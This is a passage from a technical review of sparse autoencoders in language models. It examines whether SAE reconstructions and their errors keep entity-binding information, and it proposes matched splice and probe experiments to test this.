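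Zhou trained top-k SAEs at five places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 32 active latents and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. For each property, Zhou looked for the single latent that matched it best, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a latent is more active on a randomly chosen image with the property than on one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Linear probe | Best single latent | Share of the probe's advantage over guessing |
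|---|---|---|---|
| Worker present | 1.000 | 0.857 | 71% |
| Excavator present | 0.999 | 0.826 | 65% |
| Worker near or far | 0.823 | 0.548 | 15% |

The last column is calculated from Zhou's figures. Probes find all three properties. The objects also have fairly good latents, but the best latent for the relation is close to useless. Zhou concludes that the model spreads the relation over many units instead of giving it an identifiable feature.

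That is one of several possible explanations. The SAEs explained 80% to 84% of the variance, so part of the relation could be in the reconstruction error. It could also be spread over a few latents that work well together but badly alone, which a search for the single best latent would miss. MIB's masks cover that case, and with them the latents recovered a good part of the ordering index.

The probe may also have learned something other than nearness in general. When Zhou applied it to 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, its AUROC fell to 0.521. The object probes transferred almost perfectly, detecting a worker in 96% of these images and an excavator in all of them. If the relation probe had learned some peculiarity of the edited pairs, such as where on the ground the cut-out tends to stand, SAE training would not have rewarded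 a latent for it. The search for a relation latent would then have failed because the model has no stable variable for nearness, at least at the layer Zhou examined.

The test of the object latents may also have been easier. Photographs of workers alone and of excavators alone came from different collections, so if Zhou scored the object latents on them, a latent could do well by responding to a collection's style. The near and far images differ only in the worker's position. A fairer comparison would add and remove objects within a fixed scene, just as the study moved the worker. Zhou already has half of the material, since the editing process produced a version of each of the 355 scenes without the worker.

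## Substituting reconstructions and measuring the damage

Splicing removes the reconstruction error, which MIB's patches left in place. Researchers have published many splicing results, but most measure only how well the model predicts the next word of ordinary text.

### What a splice costs on ordinary text

In their November 2026 paper, Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layer of each of nine models. They then ran each model on the reconstructions and measured the rise in cross-entropy, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), over about 18,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, and a rise of c nats multiplies it by eᶜ. The table shows six of the nine models, with the rise in perplexity calculated from the published rise in cross-entropy.

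| Model | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Variance unexplained | Variance unexplained outside the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 8% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.089 | 9% | 4.7% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.080 | 8% | 6.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.089 | 9% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.115 | 12% | 0.04% | 33% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 27% | 1.3% | 28% |

Total unexplained variance is a poor predictor of the damage. Qwen's SAE leaves less than a hundredth as much variance unexplained as the one for Gemma-2 2B, yet splicing it in does more damage. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the largest direction removed and added that direction back afterwards, the damage to Qwen fell by 44%, to 0.065 nats. In the other eight models it fell by 1% to 11%.

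Reconstruction increased loss more in early work. Cunningham and colleagues raised the perplexity of the small model Pythia-70M from 25 to 40, a loss increase of 0.47 nats, by replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions. Even a small increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability, because language models improve slowly as training compute grows. Shu and colleagues cite a result by Gao and colleagues in which the damage from reconstruction error was comparable to cutting the model's training compute to 10% of the original.

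Many papers report loss recovered instead, which puts the intact model at 100% and a model with the activation set to zero at 0%. An early version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on gated SAEs, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), lists the losses behind its scores. For one SAE on the attention output of layer 4, the loss was 1.9699 for the intact model, 1.9824 with the reconstruction and 2.0361 with zeros, so the score is

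(2.0361 − 1.9824) / (2.0361 − 1.9699) = 0.0537 / 0.0662 = 81%.

An SAE on layer 12 did slightly less damage, 0.0117 nats against 0.0125, but its loss recovered was only 73%. Zeroing layer 12 hurts the model less, so the same damage lowers the score more. Loss recovered is therefore unreliable for comparing layers, and a study of binding has to compare them.

The damage also depends on where the reconstruction is spliced in. *Gemma Scope* reports that splicing into the residual stream does consistently more damage than splicing into the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer, although the SAEs explain about the same share of variance at all three places. The proposed reason is that one layer's output is a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error overall. Little damage from a splice at an attention layer is therefore weak evidence that the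 SAE preserves binding information, since any binding tag that other layers have written into the residual stream bypasses the splice.

Cross-entropy can improve even when a splice changes the model's behaviour. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions leave out a part of the activation that is unrelated to predicting the next token. With these reconstructions the model puts more probability on the correct next token, so the splice cost is negative. But its predictions also move about four and a half times as far from the original model's as they do with an ordinary top-k SAE. This change is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which counts any difference in the predicted probabilities, good or bad.

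This kind of pruning may be especially likely to remove binding tags. The tag on "London" does little to predict the word after "London", and the model uses it only if a later question asks about Bob. An SAE that kept only what helps predict the next token could drop the tag and still improve the average loss. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to distrust a small increase in loss after splicing as evidence that bindings have survived.

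### How averaging hides a loss of binding

Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a text depend on a binding, and that a splice reduces the model from certainty to a coin flip between two candidates on every one of them. The loss on each of those tokens rises from 0 to −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. The average over all tokens rises by

0.02 × 0.693 = 0.014 nats.

The model has lost all its entity tracking, which accounts for about a sixth of the 0.089-nat increase that Delisle and Tan measured for Gemma-2 2B. With seven candidates instead of two, the increase from lost tracking would be 0.02 × ln 7, or 0.039 nats, still less than the measured increase.

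If the whole 0.089 nats fell instead on the 2% of tokens that need a binding, each would lose about 4.4 nats, and the probability of the right answer would fall from 100% to about 1%. The measured average is therefore compatible with both no damage to binding and complete failure. The 2% is an assumption, but the same problem arises for any small share.

The effect is even smaller when measured as loss recovered. If zeroing the residual stream raised the loss by 10 nats, a splice that destroyed every binding in this example would lower loss recovered by 0.14 percentage points.

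Explained variance has a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the frequent ones. These figures are more relevant to whether binding is readable than to whether it survives, but they show that an SAE can explain much of the variance while failing to recover most of the rarer features.

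### Splices scored on tasks

Task accuracy avoids the dilution because every question counts. Anders and Bloom (2024) tested spliced versions of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The intact model got 26.6% right. Accuracy fell little with splices in early layers but appreciably with splices in late ones. Predicting LAMBADA's last words takes more context than ordinary next-word prediction, but a model can fail for many reasons other than a lost binding.

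The same experiments revealed a problem for any test of long-context retrieval. The SAEs were trained on 128-token passages, and their reconstructions became much worse beyond that length, particularly in early layers. If a spliced model fails to find a fact in a long document, the reconstruction may have lost the binding, or the SAE may never have been trained on activations from so late in a text.

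In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) spliced SAEs into LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They trained the SAEs on captioned images at five of the model's layers and tested the spliced model on three sets of visual questions. Replacing activations with reconstructions only at the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing them at all tokens, including the text of the question, lowered accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

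Rajaram and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift in the data. Their SAEs were trained mostly on captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks consist of complex multiple-choice questions. Loss of binding information is unlikely to be the main cause, even though the text tokens of a multiple-choice question encode which letter goes with which option. The model's answers were incoherent, and a model that had merely confused its options would still reply with a letter. The SAEs may also have lost a great deal of ordinary content because they were extremely sparse, averaging five active latents per token.

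The good result for image tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions of images stayed coherent, because the model had already moved the visual information to the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where a bad reconstruction of the image tokens would probably have done little harm.

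Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested reconstructions on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. They trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations instead of running the language model on them. Each classifier received the activations averaged over all tokens, so these tasks cannot test for additive binding tags. In the notation of the earlier example, one text gives Paris + t₀ and London + t₁, the swapped text gives London + t₀ and Paris + t₁, and the two sums are identical. Cho and colleagues also measured the ordinary damage from splicing reconstructions into the language model, which varied with the evaluation text. An SAE could therefore do badly on artificial prompts about names and cities because its training data contained few texts like them.

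Indirect object identification comes closer to binding. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* replaces activations in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for sentences about Mary and John, then measures how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" survives. It uses the difference between the two names' log-probabilities because accuracy can stay the same while the preference weakens. The hand-built dictionary did very well on this test. However, the test replaces only selected parts of the circuit and leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. It also lacks a control task that uses the same names without requiring the model to track them, so a drop in the preference could come from poor reconstruction of the names themselves.

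Delisle and Tan ran the same task in several models on top of a full residual-stream reconstruction. They tried to change the model's answer by copying the values of five latents from another prompt, and compared the results with those of the same kind of edit for subject–verb agreement, such as changing "is" to "are".

| Model | Agreement edits that worked | Indirect-object edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
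| Gemma-2 2B | 77% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 0.4% |

These figures are for standard SAEs. The contrast in the first three models is large, but it is weak evidence about whether reconstructions preserve the relation between the names. Delisle and Tan chose the five latents from the 50 whose removal did the most damage on Wikipedia text. Singular and plural nouns are common enough to have latents among those 50, whereas changing "Mary" to another name probably needs latents for particular names. The controls included a run on the unedited reconstruction. Accuracy on that run would be a true splice result for the task, but the published success rates are only for the edits.

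### Replacing several layers at once

Because binding information passes through several layers, one might want to replace the activations at all of them with reconstructions. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, did this in Gemma-2 9B with sets of four to seven layers. Ordinary SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 5 to 11. They then trained SAEs only on the part of each layer's activation that a linear map could not predict from the previous chosen layer, and the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 nats.

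They also compared the joint damage with the sum of the damage from each layer alone:

OI(S) = Δ_S − Σ Δ_ℓ,

where Δ_S is the rise in loss from replacing all the layers in the set S, and Δ_ℓ the rise from replacing layer ℓ by itself. They call the difference overinteraction. In the smaller Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, meaning that the joint damage was well below the sum. Single-layer costs therefore can't simply be added up to predict what happens when every layer runs on reconstructions.

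The damage depends heavily on whether errors can accumulate. In the runs above, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had altered. Poduval and colleagues also ran a "teacher-forced" version, in which each SAE received activations from an unmodified run of the model. The loss then rose by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats with the new SAEs.

This second figure is easy to misread because, once the last chosen layer has been overwritten at every position, earlier layers can affect the output only through that last reconstruction. In Gemma-2 9B, the last chosen layer was 26 of 42. If the lookup is finished by that layer, the test doesn't measure whether it would work on reconstructions.

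In the first version, a model whose perplexity has risen at least fivefold will probably fail at entity tracking along with much else. Single-layer splices just before the lookup are therefore more informative about binding, even though they test less of the model.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

Gurnee (2024) replaced each activation in GPT-2 Small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions did more harm than the random points, which Gurnee called pathological. In the residual stream, they changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much, as measured by KL divergence. If SAE errors systematically affect information the model uses, binding information could be among what they affect.

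Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that much of the gap came from the choice of random error. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary mostly along a few. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so on average such an error has only 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction. Most of the error therefore lies in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model is not very sensitive to changes there.

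Lee and Heimersheim therefore built errors from the difference between two random activations,

d = x₁ − x₂,

scaled to the required length. They used either real activations or artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. An earlier baseline had used the difference between a random activation and x itself. They rejected it because subtracting x removes part of the original content, which does more harm than other changes of the same length.

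With the new baseline, random errors did about as much harm as SAE errors at layer 6, across SAEs with many levels of sparsity. At other layers the two were generally closer than before, but how close varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not determine why. They tested only GPT-2 Small. They also averaged KL divergence over ordinary text, so the dilution problem applies here too. SAE errors could be no worse than realistic random errors on average but much worse on the few tokens that depend on a binding.

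Their experiments also show that the length of an error is a poor guide to its effect. When they moved activations gradually along the error's direction, the model's predictions hardly changed at first and then changed steadily. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output behaved differently from ordinary ones. Their errors were long but did little harm up to a length of about 50, after which the damage rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

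*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives another reason to think that the errors are mostly mild. It moves one activation in steps towards another and records when the model's response changes most sharply. Moving towards the SAE reconstruction of the target had almost the same effect as moving towards the target itself, but the sharp change came slightly later, a sign that the reconstruction had lost some information. One would expect a small loss like this whether or not it included binding information.

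SAE errors are not pure noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector from the activation.

### A matched splice test

No published experiment appears to have run a large language model on SAE reconstructions and compared its entity tracking with a matched task that needs no binding. The toy transformer kept its full accuracy, but its SAEs had been trained on the task itself. The standard benchmark, SAEBench, does not provide this comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its measures, which cover tasks such as classifying texts from a few latents, labelling latents, and separating stored facts about an entity, but none of the six tests binding in context.

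The test needs two tasks with nearly the same wording. The binding task uses the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Bob lives in" and measures how often the model ranks "London" above "Paris". The control uses the text "Bob likes chess. Bob lives in London. Bob lives in" and is scored the same way. Both tasks require the reconstruction to preserve "London" and the model to copy it, but the binding task also requires the model to track which person lives in London.

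For each task one computes the retained accuracy,

R = (A_spliced − c) / (A_intact − c),

where A is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, here 0.5. R is 1 if the splice does no harm and 0 if the model is reduced to guessing. Subtracting c matters when tasks have different numbers of options. A spliced accuracy of 0.74 is about halfway to guessing if there are two cities, but if there are seven boxes and the intact model scores 0.95, R is 0.74.

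The experiment needs a noise control because binding may simply be more fragile. The same prompts should also run with x replaced by x plus a random error of the same length as the SAE's, built from the difference of two activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did. Those activations should come from ordinary text, because the difference between two activations from the binding prompts might contain the difference between two binding tags, and adding it would then partly swap Alice and Bob.

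The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Task | Intact accuracy | With reconstructions | R | With random errors | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, two cities | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| One person, one city | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The control retains 0.40 more than the binding task with reconstructions, but only 0.02 more with random errors of the same size. This difference of 0.38 would be evidence that the SAE loses binding information in particular. If random errors had also produced a gap of 0.40, it would mean that the binding task breaks more easily under any error.

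The binding prompts also allow a second control without additional prompts, which is to check whether the spliced model still assigns higher probability to both "Paris" and "London" than to a city that the text does not mention. If it does, but chooses between the two at random, it has kept the set of cities but lost the pairing.

Accuracy can still mislead if the intact model is more confident on one task than the other. Suppose the right city leads by 8 logits in the control and by 2 in the binding task. A reconstruction error that reduces both leads by 3 logits leaves accuracy at 100% in the control but makes every answer in the binding task wrong. Researchers should therefore report the leads as well, or make the control harder until its lead is similar to the binding task's.

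The splice should cover every token except the beginning-of-sequence token. *Gemma Scope* left that token out of SAE training, and Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1 8B the largest direction's dominance comes mostly from the first position. Prompts should be no longer than the texts the SAE was trained on.

Repeating the test at each layer would show whether the damage is tied to the lookup. If the reconstructions harm binding, R for the binding task should be low before the lookup (layers 16 to 18 in gemma-2-2b-it) and rise towards its value for the control task afterwards. A low R after the lookup would suggest some other kind of damage. Splicing reconstructions into only the list, or only the question, would show whether the harm comes from a mismatch between tags the SAE has shrunk and tags it has left unchanged.

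Much of this can be done with existing SAEs. *Gemma Scope* includes seven dictionary widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, with several levels of sparsity for each. If R for binding rose steadily with width or with the number of active latents, that would suggest the loss comes from limited capacity. If it stayed low while the control's R approached 1, that would be stronger evidence for a more basic limit. These SAEs were trained on the base model, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues located the lookup in the instruction-tuned version, so we would first need to check that the lookup happens in the same layers of the base model.

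Detecting small differences would require several SAEs for each setting. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and on many benchmark measures each seed had a different best variant. The number of prompts also matters. With 1,000 two-way questions and a spliced accuracy near 0.75, the standard error of R is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect the gap in the invented table but not a gap of a few hundredths.

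## What the reconstruction error contains

A splice that damages entity tracking would show that the reconstruction error matters, but not why. The SAE might have missed the binding tags or other content, or the reconstruction might be distorted in a way that disrupts later layers. Some researchers have studied the error vector by measuring how predictable it is and what a second SAE can learn from it. Others have removed it from a circuit, the set of components behind one behaviour, to see what stops working. None of these studies tests binding in context, but their results affect how one would test it.

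### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a simple formula can predict. They ran public SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

e ≈ Bx.

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and scored it on the rest. Bx explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents.

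Shrinkage alone could make the error linearly predictable. If an SAE made every activation x 10% too short, the error would be 0.1x, which a linear map could predict perfectly. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage were the whole explanation, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x would be near 1. It was about 0.5, so B captures more than shrinkage.

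A missing dictionary direction would also show up as linear error. If an SAE never represents a unit direction u, its error always includes (u·x)u, which is a linear function of x. In the middle layers, with about 60 active latents, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew from thousands of latents to hundreds of thousands, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues infer that the features wider dictionaries pick up were part of the linear error in smaller ones. The trend also suggests that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but this was measured on few SAEs.

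They propose that the error has three ingredients:

e = (features missing from the dictionary) + (dense content) + (error that the SAE introduces).

Dense content is anything that a sparse sum of directions cannot express. Introduced error comes from latents with the wrong direction or value. One hypothesis is that missing features and dense content are mostly linear error, while introduced error is mostly nonlinear. To test this, researchers treated reconstructions as real activations, so that every feature was known, and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. The method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it depends on structure in real dictionaries that nobody has fully described.

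A lost binding tag could end up in either part, depending on how the SAE loses it.

| How the SAE loses the tag | What the error contains | Which part |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has no vector in the tag's direction | The whole tag, at every token | Linear |
| Stronger latents crowd out the tag at some tokens | The tag, at those tokens only | Both |
| The encoder picks a latent with the wrong tag | The true tag minus the wrong one | Mostly nonlinear |

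In the crowded-out case, suppose the tag is +1 or −1 and the SAE drops it at a random half of the tokens. The best linear prediction of the error is half the tag at every token. This explains half of the error's variance, and the other half counts as nonlinear error.

The overall split is weak evidence about any one variable, because Engels and colleagues average the regression score over all the activation's dimensions. However, the error is large in the directions where a tag is likely to be. Delisle and Tan found that more than 99.7% of the total reconstruction error lies outside the direction with the most variance.

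### What another SAE finds in the error

To see whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. They took the errors from an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts are about equal in size. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, with only a small difference between the linear error (54%) and the nonlinear error (59%). A language model then labeled 1,000 random latents from each SAE and used each label to predict where the latent is active. Its predictions were slightly better for the linear-error latents, by about 5 percentage points.

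A test based on the size of the error showed a clearer contrast between its linear and nonlinear parts. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical size, its squared length is almost a linear function of the vector. For example, suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions y₁ and y₂, and sizes 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The vector's dot product with 3y₁ + 4y₂ is then 9 when only the first is active, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are, which equals its squared length each time. Across 329 SAEs, linear probes on x predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

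The nonlinear error still affects the language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues spliced in either x̂ plus the linear error or x̂ plus the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the lost next-word prediction performance each restored. Each error restored roughly as much as its size would predict, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. Because this result is an average over ordinary text, it doesn't show whether either error restores entity tracking. Running the same two splices with existing SAEs on questions about Alice and Bob would test this directly.

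To test whether the error came from a weak encoder or an unsuitable dictionary, Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Choosing better among existing latents therefore recovers little overall.

SAE outputs for the previous layer's residual stream, and for the attention and feed-forward outputs added since, also predicted 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20. Some of what a residual-stream SAE misses is therefore in the reconstruction of an earlier component. Kissane and colleagues found latents in attention outputs for the right-hand side of "and", which shows that a relation can have latents there, so researchers looking for binding latents should search earlier components too.

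Nobody appears to have searched the SAEs trained on reconstruction errors for binding latents, and the labelling test would be a poor way to do it. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that searching for vectors with an obvious meaning could miss binding IDs. A better search would check whether any latent's direction aligns with the known difference between binding vectors.

### SAEs trained on one subject

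If the linear error consists partly of features that the dictionary had no room for, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should leave less linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on general text.

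The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than general SAEs and degraded the model less when spliced into it. Their errors were also less linearly predictable. This fits the idea that a general SAE leaves out learnable features because its capacity is limited. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in an SAE with 34 million latents.

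O'Neill and colleagues report higher nonlinear error for the medical SAEs and describe their remaining error as "more purely nonlinear". They measure this error as a share of the activation's variance, so taken literally, the absolute amount of nonlinear error rose while the total error fell. Training on a narrower subject may have reduced the linear error but increased the nonlinear error.

The same experiment would be informative on text full of people, places and possessions. If an SAE trained on such text kept the binding tags that a general SAE of the same size loses, the general SAE's limited capacity and training text would explain the loss. If the specialised SAE also lost the tags, that would strengthen the evidence for a limit of sparse coding itself. The toy transformer's SAEs are an extreme case of specialisation, since they were trained only on binding prompts, and they reconstructed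 the address almost perfectly.

### Error nodes in circuits

Circuit analysis can show whether the error matters for a particular behaviour because it includes the error in the computation it studies. Statistics over many activations can't show this. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are SAE latents and reconstruction errors at particular tokens. Because x = x̂ + e, the graph computes exactly what the model does. Each latent is a single number that may have a readable label, while each error node is an unlabelled vector with as many entries as the activation.

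They measured each node's importance on pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which the model should continue with "is" and "are" respectively. A node's indirect effect is the change in the log-probability difference between the two verbs when the node alone takes its value from the other prompt. Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold and called them a circuit.

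To check whether a circuit C explains the behaviour, they set every node outside it to its average over the dataset and computed the faithfulness

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

m is the average preference for the right verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as M and 0 if it does no better than ∅.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, an SAE circuit of about 500 nodes explained most of Gemma-2 2B's performance, while a circuit of raw neurons needed around 50,000 to explain half. The comparison favors the SAE circuits, because one error node can stand in for many neurons. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits broke down, and even large ones could not reach full performance. Removing the error nodes in attention and feed-forward layers hurt performance less.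 The latents were needed too, since removing a few of them eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error node left in place.

Attribution graphs use error nodes in a similar way, often with transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder is a sparse network that computes a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and its error is the difference from the real output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a graph in which error nodes, like the words of the prompt, influence later nodes but have no incoming influence, so any explanation traced back to an error node stops there. The graph keeps only the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence. If binding information were in the errors, a graph for a question about Bob should have large error nodes at the cities or the last token, and few latents that distinguish Bob's city from Alice's.

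Replacing the SAE's errors with their average across prompts would be a bad way to test binding. In prompts that share a template, the first city always comes at the same token and always has the tag for "first". If the SAE missed that tag, every error at that token would contain it, and so would the average. The replacement would remove the differences between cities but keep the tags, so the model could still use them to track entities even though the SAE never reconstructed them. Setting the errors to zero avoids this, and at a single layer it is the same as splicing in the SAE's reconstruction.

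### The error nodes behind subject–verb agreement

A 2025 AI Safety Camp project studied the role of residual-stream error nodes in one of these circuits, using Gemma-2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs. The task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb should be "go", to agree with "girls". The circuit contains a long series of error nodes at the last token, in layers before a layer-18 latent for a plural subject. These nodes connect strongly to each other and weakly to the surrounding latents. The team suspected that the errors contained early stages of the plural-subject latent.

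The team first had to fix the faithfulness score, F. On prompts where the model barely prefers either verb, the denominator is close to zero and F can take extreme values. If the whole model's preference is 0.5, the averaged model's 0.4 and the circuit's 1.4, F is 10. The team therefore kept only prompts on which the model preferred the right verb by more than 4 logits, which left 16,433 of 50,538, roughly a third. The score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. On the remaining prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the rest of the time. All the results below are for the prompts that were kept.

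In the main experiment, the team replaced the error nodes at the last token with their averages at every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored chosen latents to their values in the intact model. Restoring one plural-subject latent was not enough, but restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 alone had no large effect.

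The result shows that most of the errors' influence on the verb passes through latents at layers 18 and 19. It is weaker evidence of what the errors contain, because restoring a latent for "plural subject" gives the model the value that the errors would have helped it compute. The recovery would look much the same whether the errors contained partial features, complete features or nothing specific. The team similarly noted when planning the experiment that a success would not confirm their hypothesis, though a failure would have refuted it.

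The team considered three explanations for why the errors matter:

- **Cross-layer superposition.** Several layers build up a feature together, so it is incomplete until the last of them has written its share. An SAE trained on an intermediate layer has no latent for the half-built version. This was the team's original hypothesis.
- **Missing features.** The errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned. The team thought this unlikely, because agreement is so common that a dozen SAEs in a row should not all have missed the same feature.
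- **Redundant features.** The errors contain older or weaker copies of a mechanism that mostly runs through the latents. Against this, removing them did more harm than one would expect from a side mechanism.

The argument against missing features is weaker than it looks because the SAEs share a training objective, so they may all drop the same small components, even common ones. Engels and colleagues also found that SAEs of different widths have large errors on the same tokens, which suggests the failures are systematic. That finding comes from SAEs at one layer, though, while the agreement circuit involves many.

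A reader's comment on the study raised another possibility, that without the error, activations may fall outside the range that later layers normally receive, so those layers stop computing the right features. The comment proposed restoring only the linear error, then only the nonlinear error, to see which brings the performance back. If only the nonlinear part did, the errors might just be keeping the activations in their normal range. If the linear part did, the errors might contain small representations that take up several dimensions, so an SAE would have to use several dictionary vectors for little gain in reconstruction. Binding signals fit that description, with two to ten dimensions and possibly a small share of the variance.

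One of the project's researchers replied that patching only the error nodes, using values from a prompt with the other verb form, raised the model's preference for the other verb. Errors that only kept activations in range should not push the model towards a particular answer. The test would still be worth running, but its nonlinear outcome would be ambiguous because an SAE that drops a tag at some tokens puts part of the tag into the nonlinear error. Even if that part of the error produced a recovery, it could still contain information. The linear outcome would not distinguish between the team's three explanations.

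### Agreement as a stand-in for binding

Subject-verb agreement resembles binding because the verb has to match its subject even when another noun comes between them. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to link "singular" to the athlete and "plural" to the managers, then choose a verb that matches the athlete. If it recorded only that the sentence contains a singular noun and a plural noun, it could not choose the correct verb.

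Subject-verb agreement is a poor test of binding. A noun carries its own grammatical number, so the model does not have to learn an arbitrary pairing from the text, as it does with Bob and London. Number has only two values, and it is common enough for SAEs to have latents that track it across a whole phrase. When both nouns are plural, as with the girls and the assistants, the model can get the verb right without knowing which noun is the subject. The test also never requires the number of the other noun, whereas a question about Alice or Bob can require either city. The agreement study shows that reconstruction errors can be important to a computation that moves information between words, but it doesn't show that relations are harder to reconstruct than other things.

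### Errors that correct the latents

An error can also change along with the latents without storing anything separate from them. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of top-k SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent at the earlier layer to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A latent that enters the top k jumps from zero to about the size of the smallest active latent, even if the activation hardly changed. Together, the latents that entered or left changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and the error changed in the opposite direction to make up the difference.

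In a prediction task on subject–verb agreement, Li predicted the new latent values at layer 4 of Pythia-70M in two ways and wrote them into the model, keeping the old reconstruction error. The method with far more accurate latents was worse at predicting the change in verb preference. It was off by 0.285 logits on average, against 0.146 for the other method and 0.237 for predicting no change. Because the old error was wrong for the new latents, adding it to the more accurate latents produced a worse activation than adding it to the less accurate ones. A ReLU SAE, whose latents rise smoothly from zero, showed very little of this effect.

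Suppose the binding tag is +1 in one text and −1 in another, but the SAE reconstructs them as +1.4 and −1.4. The errors are −0.4 and +0.4. A probe on the errors could tell the two texts apart perfectly, even though the reconstruction contains all of the binding information and the error only corrects the tag's size. Swapping the errors would change the first text's tag from +1 to 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 and raise the probability of the model's original answer.

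### A probe-and-swap test

Showing that binding information is concentrated in the error requires comparing binding with a control variable. The easier half of this comparison uses linear probes. Separate probes on the activation x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e predict, at each city, whether it belongs to the first or the second person. A second set of probes predicts a control variable that is present at the same tokens and has a difference vector of about the same length, such as whether the text is in the past or the present tense. If binding is concentrated in the error, the binding probe should lose more accuracy than the control probe when going from x to x̂.

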